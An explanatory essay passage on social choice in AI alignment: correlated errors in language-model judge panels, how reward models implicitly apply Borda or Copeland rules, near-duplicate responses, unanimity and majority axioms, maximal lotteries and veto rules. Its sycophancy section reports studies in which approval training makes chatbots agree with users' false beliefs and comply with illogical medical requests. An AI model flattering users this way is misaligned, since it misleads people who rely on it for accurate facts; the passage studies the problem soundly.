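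Independence is the assumption that real groups seem most likely to break. Suppose all 101 patients read the same newspaper article about the scan. Four in five such articles are sound, and each reader of a sound article has a 70% chance of being right. One in five is misleading, and each reader's chance falls to 20%. Each patient is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). But the majority is now almost always right when the article is sound and almost always wrong when it isn't, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more readers wouldn't raise that above 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same pattern in more general models, where the chance of a correct majority levels off, for example at the chance that the group's evidence isn't misleading.

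The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Franz Dietrich that nobody can have evidence for both of Condorcet's main assumptions at once, even when both are true. Roughly, to show that people are usually right, one must look at their record over many questions. But some questions fool nearly everyone, so across many questions people's mistakes are correlated.

### How much language models share their errors

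Developers increasingly use panels of language models to check facts and judge answers, in the hope that different models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. If the models had made errors independently, at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. The best single model was right on 71.8%, almost as many as the full panel.

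Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In the formula, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped.

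Kohli counts an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators chose it, so a model marked wrong on an ambiguous sentence may just have read it differently. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate test with fixed correct answers it was worth 1.99. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten humans is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but this estimate uses simulated panels drawn from the pooled answers rather than following actual people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could share fewer or more errors.

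The same problem occurs with legal questions, where there is less room for interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The majority often outvoted the correct models because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

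A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many approvals a panel should require. The best number depends on how the models' errors overlap, which can differ between cases that should be approved and cases that should be rejected. It also depends on the relative harm of accepting something false and rejecting something true. A health service that considers dangerous advice worse than delay might require seven of nine models to approve a leaflet. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a value judgement about which mistakes are worse, even when the question is factual.

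### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Three patients, Dana, Eli and Farah, answer the two questions about the scan. They agree that the chatbot should recommend the scan only if it saves enough lives and saving them is worth the false alarms.

| | Fact: it prevents at least 1 death per 1,000 | Value: that would be worth the false alarms | Conclusion: recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
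| Eli | No | Yes | No |
| Farah | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each patient is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The chatbot recommends the scan if the health service takes votes on the premises and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it takes a vote on the conclusion.

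When all the premises are factual, voting on each one can be far more accurate than voting directly on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on two claims, both true, and 101 voters are each right 60% of the time on each claim, independently. Majorities will accept both claims about 96% of the time. But only about 36% of the voters will accept both claims and so support the conclusion, which means a direct vote will almost always reject it.

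On the other hand, premise voting overrides Eli and Farah, who both oppose the recommendation, and it ignores any reason that isn't on the list, such as a worry Farah might have about who will see her scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the order of the votes can also matter if a group votes on the propositions one at a time and lets earlier results bind later ones. Suppose the patients vote first on the recommendation and then on the value question. They reject the recommendation and agree that saving the lives would be worth it. To stay consistent, they must then declare that the scan doesn't save enough lives, although two of the three think it does and nobody has looked at a trial.

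The health service can avoid the dilemma here by not putting the fact to a vote. If good trials show that the scan prevents enough deaths, Eli no longer has a reason to oppose it, and both methods lead to recommending it by two votes to one. If they show that it doesn't, all three patients should oppose it. This works because majority votes on separate propositions can contradict one another only when the contradiction requires at least three propositions, and once the fact is fixed, only the value question and the recommendation are left. If the trials are inconclusive, the service can give everyone the same estimate and ask what the chatbot should do based on it.

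Recommendations that rest on two contested values are harder to check. No trial can settle the disagreement over either value, so the dilemma may remain, and somebody has to choose between the two voting methods.

### How approval rewards agreeable falsehoods

People who vote on such questions may get their facts from a chatbot, and training a chatbot on raters' approval can make it more likely to confirm what its users already believe. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the raters to the finished model.

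Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that raters prefer replies that agree with the user, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may think that agreement is kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The reward model learns from these choices to score agreement more highly, and training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring replies.

Suppose a user wrongly says that antibiotics cure colds, and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. If agreeing replies score 1 point higher than corrections, training at strength β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. At β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time.

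A model doesn't always become more sycophantic when most raters prefer agreement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so lopsided results have extra influence on the average. For example, an agreeing reply might beat nine corrections by 60 to 40 and lose to a tenth, an unusually good one, by 99 to 1. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the corrections have a slightly higher average score. Conversely, under strong training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. An evaluator who only counts how often raters prefer agreement could miss either effect.

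To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's mistaken belief, with the user either tentatively suggesting a wrong answer or challenging the model's first answer and asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

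The researchers then checked whether these scores predict behaviour. They had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger batch made the selected reply sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes the change in sycophancy. The 30–40% figure needs more careful interpretation, because it describes public reward models and replies written under instructions to agree or disagree. It also means that corrections scored higher on most prompts.

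Other reports describe finished products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how a typical model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

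Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the problem. One is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt rate the replies, since people who hold a false belief will tend to reward agreement with it. They offer this as a conjecture and didn't test it. The other is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is exactly 1 point in the antibiotics example. But developers can apply the penalty only if they can reliably recognise agreement and already know which of the users' beliefs are false.

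### Accuracy as a floor

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum requirements that no group's preferences can override, so accuracy would no longer be left to raters. Under these requirements, a system should aim to solve the user's actual problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. A system is accurate if its claims match the world and honest if they match its own probabilities, so it can be honest and mistaken. Preferences would still decide trade-offs that no outside benchmark can settle, such as economic growth against conservation and, presumably, whether the scan is worth the false alarms.

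Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate AI but reward replies that feel right, and that what feels right depends on misconceptions that millions share. For example, surveys in high-income countries find that the typical respondent underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Kazeev and Phan would therefore measure accuracy with calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores instead of asking raters. A system is calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.

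The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. For example, if three chatbots forecast whether each of five clinics will meet its vaccination target, and four clinics do, the outcome is 1 for those four and 0 for the fifth, and the chatbot with the lowest score has the best forecasts by this measure.

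| Forecast for every clinic | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 100% | (4 × 0² + 1²) / 5 | 0.20 |
| 50% | (5 × 0.5²) / 5 | 0.25 |

A rater might well prefer the chatbot that sounded certain, but that chatbot scores worse than the one that said 80%. The score also rewards a system for reporting its actual estimate. If a system's best estimate is q and it reports p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. With an estimate of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

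Calibration alone is a low standard. The chatbot that said 80% for every clinic was perfectly calibrated here, but its forecasts did not help identify which clinic would fail. A chatbot that gave 95% to the four successful clinics and 20% to the one that failed would score 0.01. An evaluator should therefore report a forecasting score alongside calibration.

Critics may object that whoever decides what counts as a settled fact gains power over everyone else. Some governments already require AI models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that a system can't meet the accuracy requirement under such laws, and that developers must obey or leave the market. They also consider the criticism that the floor reflects only the culture of the West since the Enlightenment.

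They reply that a standard can have a cultural origin and still be tested against something outside that culture. A forecast about a clinic is right or wrong whatever the local majority thinks. They add that democratic agreement doesn't make a claim true, and that a company that trains on raters' preferences also gives power to the few raters it could afford to hire. To keep the minimum standard open to correction, they would publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

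The reply about outside standards is convincing for forecasts, because events show whether they were right. It is weaker for questions about history or the causes of poverty, where an expert has to decide the correct answers. Somebody also has to choose the test questions, and a system that predicts vaccination rates well may still be wrong about vaccine side effects. Choosing an outcome to measure can be a value judgement. Kazeev and Phan say that advice about education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user or treat it as a matter of legitimate disagreement. Probabilities make the objection less serious, since a system can give a claim an 85% probability without anyone declaring the matter settled. But developers who penalise agreement with false beliefs still have to decide which beliefs count as false.

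### Pooling the evidence behind beliefs

A group can also combine the evidence behind its members' beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. Suppose three doctors initially think there is a 10% chance that a new drug causes rashes. Each then sees a different set of patients, and what each doctor sees is four times as likely if the drug causes rashes as if it doesn't. Each doctor multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 4, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31%, so all three vote that the drug doesn't cause rashes.

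A system that pooled their evidence would multiply the initial odds by 4 three times. The result is 64 to 9, or about 88%, so the drug probably does cause rashes. The unanimous vote was wrong because each doctor had too little evidence to change their mind, and a vote doesn't record how much each doctor's estimate had risen. Averaging the three probabilities wouldn't help either, since all three are 31%.

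Pooling also accounts for shared sources if the system knows where the evidence came from. If the three doctors had all read about the same set of patients, the system should count that evidence once and stay at 31%. A vote count would be the same whether the doctors had read about the same patients or different ones.

But pooling requires much more from participants and from the system. People often can't or won't say why they believe something. They must also agree on which explanations are possible and how strongly each piece of evidence supports each one. If one doctor thinks that such a set of patients is four times as likely when the drug causes rashes and another thinks it is equally likely either way, the evidence alone won't settle their dispute. A language model that weighs the evidence for them may introduce its own errors, and its reasoning is much harder for participants to check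 than a vote count.

Pooling knowledge also can't replace a vote on values. Farah's dread of biopsies explains why she opposes the scan, but it isn't evidence that Dana should oppose it. The health service could pool what its doctors know about how many lives the scan saves, give all the patients the resulting estimate, and then ask them to vote on whether saving that many lives is worth the false alarms.

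## Identifying the voting rule inside a system and testing it

When patients vote on whether a scan is worth its false alarms, they can ask beforehand how the health service will count the votes. If the service instead trains a reward model on patients' comparisons of chatbot replies, the training also applies a voting rule, though the service may never write it down. An evaluator can work out which rule it is and test it like any other.

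Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether to have the scan. Reply A recommends it, reply B sets out the benefits and risks, and reply C tells the user to ask a doctor. The service asks 100 patients to rank the three replies.

| Number of patients | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 15 | A | C | B |
| 22 | B | C | A |
| 23 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 62 to 38. But 45 patients rank A last, while only 15 rank B last.

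### The Borda count inside a reward model

For any two replies, let P be the share of patients who prefer the first, and let d be the gap between the two replies' scores. Write σ(d) for the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from that gap. Developers choose the scores that minimise a penalty for bad predictions, added up over all pairs:

penalty = −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d))

If the first reply's score rises slightly, this penalty changes at a rate of σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change to a reply's score can lower the total penalty, so these differences must cancel out over all of that reply's comparisons. For A, this means:

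[σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.55] + [σ(r(A) − r(C)) − 0.55] = 0

The two predicted shares must add up to 1.10, but neither has to equal 0.55. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.32 and A about 0.36, which leads to these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 51% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 59% |
| B preferred to C | 62% | 58% |

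Every prediction is off by about four percentage points, but each reply's total is correct, at 1.10 for A, 1.07 for B and 0.83 for C. They match the Borda count, which gives A 110 points, B 107 and C 83.

The scores must also follow the same order as the totals. If each reply counts as tied with itself, which adds one half to every total, then a reply with score t has a predicted total of σ(t − r(A)) + σ(t − r(B)) + σ(t − r(C)). This sum rises with t, so a reply with a higher total must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

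The proof assumes that developers know the true split on every pair and can give each reply any score. Neither condition holds for real reward models, so they only approximate the Borda count.

The Borda count rewards replies that are widely acceptable. B loses to A head to head but comes within three points of it because few patients dislike B. Critics object that the method can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

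Many developers simplify the data before fitting by replacing the split on each pair with the majority's choice. The fit then treats a majority of 55 to 45 the same as a majority of 100 to 0. It ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A has two wins, B has one and C has none. Because this change to the voting rule happens during data preparation, an evaluator who reads only the training code could miss it.

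### How a paraphrase can change the winner

Suppose the developers add a fourth reply, C2, which slightly rewords C's advice to ask a doctor. Patients rank C2 next to C and split evenly over which wording is better. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

A still wins 55% of its comparisons, because it beats C2 by the same margin as it beats C. B now wins 45% against A and 62% against each of the other two, for an average of 56.3%. B therefore overtakes A in the Borda count, although 55 of the 100 patients rank A first. This happens because B wins more often against C than A does, and the fit now counts that comparison twice.

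*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, turns this problem into a formal test. A near-duplicate is a response that says almost the same thing as another one. When developers add a near-duplicate and refit the reward model, two things should happen:

- The original and the near-duplicate should receive almost the same score.
- The scores of all the existing responses should barely move, and the movement should shrink towards zero as the near-duplicate gets closer to the original.

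The standard fit fails the second condition. Even an exact copy of C would put B ahead of A, so making the copy more precise doesn't help.

Near-identical options are rare in elections but common among language model replies. Developers usually get the replies for comparison by sampling from a model, which may word its most common answer in 20 ways and a rarer answer in only one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

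*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* addresses this by giving less weight to responses in crowded areas. Developers first represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. They then weight each response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. If A and B each cover a third of the space, and C and C2 split the remaining third equally, A and B get a weight of one third each and C and C2 get one sixth each. When developers fit the model, they multiply the penalty for each pair by the weights of both responses.

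With these weights, and with each reply again counted as tied with itself, A's average share is 0.533 and B's is 0.523. The same calculation gives the same shares without C2, so A wins again. The researchers proved that the weighted fit passes the near-duplicate test if similar responses get similar results in comparisons. They also trained neural networks with both methods and found that near-duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more.

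Someone has to choose the similarity measure for the weighted fit. "Ask your doctor" and "ask your pharmacist" may be close together in a language model's internal representation, but a patient who can't get a doctor's appointment would care about the difference. If the measure treats the two as near-duplicates, they share the weight of one vote.

B's victory may be a good result for a service that wants to avoid replies that many patients dislike. But the service should choose B for that reason, and the choice shouldn't depend on how many ways the developers phrased C.

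### Testing for unanimity and majority

The next two tests come from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). A reward model passes the unanimity test if it scores one response higher than another whenever everyone prefers the first. Economists call this property Pareto optimality.

The majority test applies when some ranking of the responses agrees with the majority on every pair. The reward model must then produce that ranking if it can represent it. For the three original replies, the ranking is A, B, C. If majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the test does not apply. A weaker version requires only that the model rank a response first when most people do.

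A reward model that can give every response any score passes the unanimity test. If everyone prefers one response to another, each person gives the preferred response more Borda points, so its total is higher. The standard fit fails the majority test, though. It ranks A, B and C correctly until C2 is added, then puts B above A, so it fails even the weaker version of the test. It can also fail without near-duplicates. If 55 people rank A, B, C and the other 45 rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 145 Borda points to 110.

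The Copeland rule passes both tests when it can output any ranking. It also keeps A in first place after C2 is added, because A beats every other reply. But it can fail the near-duplicate test when majorities form a cycle. If each of three options has one win, adding a copy of one option that ties with the original gives a second win to the option that beats them both.

### When limited features overrule everyone

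Real reward models calculate a response's score from its features. This lets them score responses nobody has rated, but it means they can't set each response's score independently. In the simplest kind, the linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets only the weights. This corresponds to keeping a language model's internal representation fixed and training one final layer on top of it. Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can fail the unanimity test even with complete and accurate data on everyone's preferences.

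Suppose, for example, that a reward model's only inputs are a reply's length and courtesy, both measured relative to reply Y.

| Reply | Length | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.005 | 0.005 |

Sixty patients like long, courteous replies and care twice as much about courtesy as about length, so they rank W first, then X, Z and Y. The other 40 want short replies and don't care about courtesy, so they rank Z first, then Y, X and W. All 100 prefer Z to Y, because Z is slightly more courteous and slightly shorter.

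The Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.19 and courtesy about 0.12. Z loses more for being shorter than it gains for being more courteous, so the model scores Y above Z even though all 100 patients prefer Z to Y.

The model has only two weights to fit all six comparisons. W and X differ greatly from Y and Z, so predictions for pairs that mix the two groups depend heavily on the weights, and errors there add a lot to the penalty. Y and Z are so similar that the model predicts an almost even split between them whatever the weights. Ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the penalty, so the fitted model gets their order wrong and has smaller errors on the other pairs.

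The failure matters even though the two scores differ by less than a thousandth, because the same weights apply to every other reply. All 100 patients would also prefer a reply that is a full unit shorter and a full unit more courteous than another, but the model scores it about 0.07 lower. Strong training on these scores would make the chatbot less courteous and more long-winded than any patient wants.

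Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar fitting methods also fail the majority test. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a wrong value in the proof but say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that correcting it does not change the result.

Using majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that a fit that penalises only disagreement with the majority passes the majority test. But they also show that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if its only input is the majority winner of each pair. Such a rule treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 100 to 0, so when the features make it impossible to respect every majority, it may violate a unanimous one.

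Their repair uses the Copeland rule but keeps a separate record of unanimous preferences. It works as follows:

1. Count each response's head-to-head wins.
2. Rule out every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. Among the rankings that the remaining sets of weights can produce, find the response with the most wins that can come first, and put it there.
4. Fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

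This rule passes the unanimity and majority tests. It also puts a response first if most people rank it first, and moving a winning response up someone's ranking never makes it lose. In the example, the rule returns W, X, Z, Y, which matches the 60 patients' ranking and places Z above Y, as everyone prefers.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that each person's ranking follows from some set of weights on the same features. If a patient cares about something the features leave out, there may be no ranking that respects every unanimous preference, and the procedure can't fill even the first place. The rule also lacks separability, the property that if two groups separately arrive at the same ranking, combining their votes produces that ranking again. Ge and colleagues adapted another voting method, the Kemeny rule, to linear models, and this version keeps separability but loses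 unanimity. They present their results as theory and don't claim that their rule trains better chatbots.

### What enforcing the tests costs

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that using a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. For polynomial reward models with any fixed limit on the degree, they construct a set of responses and three voters for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They do the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on the size of the parameters.

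The constructions need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials, the number rises roughly with the square of the degree. The proofs therefore show that some dataset defeats each model, but not that typical datasets do. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that such datasets also exist for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Hollender and Kraiczy also consider changing the data. Each comparison has a direction, such as "shorter and more courteous", and a length, which is how far apart the two responses are. Common directions and large differences have more influence on the fit, which is why the preference for Z over Y was outweighed. They prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about responses it has never seen, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. They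 assume that people's preferences are linear and that at least two people differ. Unanimity can still fail if the directions are covered evenly but the lengths vary.

Developers can rescale the differences between responses so that they all have the same length. Covering all directions is much harder, because the internal representations of language models have hundreds of dimensions or more. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking which directions dominate the data, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more in directions that have few.

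Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear model and measure how far it is from passing both tests. They can add a correction, which they call slack, to each response's weighted sum, and they find the smallest total slack that satisfies the tests. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear model can rank them only in ascending or descending order. Putting the middle response first requires a correction of just over 1 to its score.

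This method works on any dataset, without assumptions about how people form their preferences. When majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle but never drops a unanimous one. But each correction is specific to one response and can't be applied to new ones. Developers therefore have to deploy the reward model without the corrections, and the guarantee no longer holds.

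Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second version that also penalises mistakes made by the weighted sum alone. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They drew 500 questions at a time and described each statement with 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
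|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus a penalty for mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The figures exclude the corrections, so they describe models that developers could deploy. Enforcing the tests does little harm on this measure, and the best method was also about four times as fast as the Bradley–Terry fit. However, the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they used to set the weights. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method can fit those preferences closely and still do badly on new statements. Holding back some questions and counting reversals on those would be a stronger test.

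### Choosing by lottery

All these methods give each response a score, so they have to break majority cycles. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other random choice beats it by majority on average.

For responses x and y, let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q:

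Σ p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) ≥ 0, added up over all x and y

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the scan example it picks A both before and after C2 arrives.

The 23 voters from the earlier example, for whom three respectable rules produced three different winners, form a cycle in which A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. In a three-option cycle, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so it picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, for example, the lottery's expected margin is zero, because it is seven times as likely to pick B, which loses to A by one vote, as C, which beats A by seven.

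Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training a language model. Developers first train a preference model, which predicts what share of people would prefer one response to another. Since it doesn't give each response a single score, it can represent a cycle. They then train the language model against opponents made from its own earlier versions. The model and an opponent answer the same prompt, the preference model predicts which answer people would prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The aim is an equilibrium, where no other model would produce answers that people prefer to this model's more than half the time.

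For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report that the equilibrium still exists and is unique with this penalty. They also report that maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee on welfare among methods that use the same kind of comparisons.

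Exact copies don't affect the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to an answer, but near-duplicates can. Suppose A beats B by 501 votes to 499, so the lottery always picks A. Developers then add A2, a reworded version of A that beats A by 501 to 499 but loses to B by the same margin. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery picks each with probability one third. A rewording that changed hardly anyone's preference has raised B's chance from zero to a third. Halpern and colleagues note that such a jump can occur however close the near-duplicate is.

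A lottery also protects minorities less than its randomness might suggest. The 45 patients who rank A last get A every time, because the majority of 55 decides the outcome. When the lottery does mix responses, two users who ask the same question may get different answers, which is easier to accept for a poem than for medical advice.

### Asking what people would accept

The rankings don't show whether the 45 patients who put A last merely prefer the other replies or think a chatbot should never recommend a scan. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that also use each person's judgment of which options are acceptable. These rules determine which options have society's consent, of which there may be several or none, and leave the choice among them to another procedure.

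Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

A simple threshold, such as passing any option that at least half the people accept, deals with the first reason. Dong and colleagues show that thresholds are essentially the only rules that treat people equally, never penalise an option for gaining acceptance, and judge each option independently.

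The disapproval veto core adapts an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin, in which a group can veto a share of the options in proportion to its size. In this version, a group can block an option if everyone in the group finds it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the population.

Suppose each of the 100 patients accepts their top two replies and rejects the third.

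| Reply | Patients who accept it | Patients who reject it | Share of replies that all rejecters prefer | Share needed for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 67% | more than 55% |
| B | 85 | 15 | 67% | more than 85% |
| C | 60 | 40 | 67% | more than 60% |

All three replies pass a majority threshold, but the veto blocks A and C, leaving only B. A had won under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery. If the 45 patients found A acceptable, though not their favourite, nobody could block it. The rankings would be the same either way, so a system that collects only rankings can't distinguish the two cases.

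One weakness of the veto core is that an option can survive even though most people reject it, if the objectors don't agree on enough better alternatives. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues propose the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option, not the whole population. The fewer people accept an option, the easier it is to block, and a majority can always block an option that all its members reject. Small groups gain little power. In a population of 100, a group of 10 can be sure of excluding about 11% of the options, compared with 10% under the veto core, while a group of 40 can exclude about 67%, compared with 40%.

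The other weakness is that near-duplicates can weaken a veto. If C2, a near-duplicate of C, joins the three replies, the 40 patients who reject C all still prefer A and B to it, but A and B are now only half of the four options. To block C, these patients must all prefer more than 60% of the options to it, so their veto fails. The approval-weighted version still blocks C here, because with 40 objectors and 60 accepters the share must only exceed a third. Counting C and C2 as one option, as the weighted fit does, would restore the original veto.

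Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to exclude those for which a clearly better one exists. For each option in a pair, they count the people who accept it and reject the other, plus those who reject both but prefer it. An option stays if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If some options are acceptable to everyone, exactly those options remain.

The researchers tested these rules on five datasets. One of them, CoVal, has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core let through a response that fewer than half the people accepted, and in 50 cases the majority threshold let through one that a minority should have been able to veto. Each of these two rules also let through less acceptable responses in most of the 175 cases where at least one response was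 acceptable to everyone. Applying the approval-weighted veto first and the pairwise comparison second avoided all three faults.

The researchers designed that combination to pass, so the more informative finding is how often the simpler rules fail on real judgements of AI responses. The results assume that people answer honestly, but a patient who merely prefers B could gain influence by calling A unacceptable. Some CoVal participants also ranked a response they had marked as unacceptable above one they hadn't, so the researchers had to adjust their rules.

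### When a failed test matters

The effect of a failed test depends partly on how developers use the scores. In the scan example, adding C2 changes A's lead over B from about 0.04 to about −0.04. If the original language model writes A and B equally often and the training strength is β = 1, A goes from 4% more likely than B to 4% less likely, which users would never notice. At β = 50, A is about 7.5 times as likely as B before C2 is added, and B is about 7.5 times as likely as A afterward. A system that always returns the top-scoring reply switches from A to B. Evaluators should therefore report the score gap and training strength along with the failure.

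A test also matters more when the situation it covers is common. Near-duplicates are common whenever a language model writes the responses, so that test deserves attention in almost any reward model. Unanimous preferences are rare among hundreds of raters, so a rule about them seldom applies. They do occur in groups of five, as in the Habermas Machine data, where the Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one in 45 of them.

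Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters most when the voters are principles instead of people. Suppose developers have a model judge responses separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then train a single reward model on all the judgements. The three principles will often agree, and if one response is better than another on all three but the reward model gives it a lower score, no weighting of the principles can justify the result. The developers should treat it as an error.

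A failed majority test is harder to interpret, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a system should pass it. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a population split between two groups that want different things. A rule that passes the test must follow the first group entirely when it makes up 51% of the population, and switch to the second when the first falls to 49%. A developer might prefer a compromise that shifts gradually as the groups change size. In the scan example, a reward model that picks B is a concern if the service is meant to give the majority's favourite, whereas picking A is a concern if it is meant to give a reply most patients can accept.

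## Measuring lost welfare and missing representation

The patients' rankings don't show how much anyone gains or loses from the reply the health service picks, just as the bus passengers' vote on masks didn't show how much was at stake for each of them. An evaluator who cares about welfare has to estimate how much welfare is lost because the system lacks this information.

Suppose 100 people compare two chatbot replies, X and Y. Each reply has a value to each person on a scale from 0 to 1.

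| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of 40 people | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If everyone votes for the reply they value more, X wins 60 to 40. But average welfare is 0.40 with X and would be 0.70 with Y, so the best choice gives 1.75 times as much welfare as the majority's choice. With Y, the 60 people in the majority would each lose only 0.1, while the other 40 would each gain 0.9.

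### Distortion as a worst case

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare a rule delivers. Social choice theorists devised the measure for elections, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied it to methods for training language models. For a method f:

distortion(f) = sup over D of [maxₓ W(x) / W(f)]

D is a population in which each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. W(x) is the average utility of response x in that population, and W(f) is the average utility of what the method chooses after unlimited comparisons. "Sup" means the highest value the ratio reaches or approaches across all populations.

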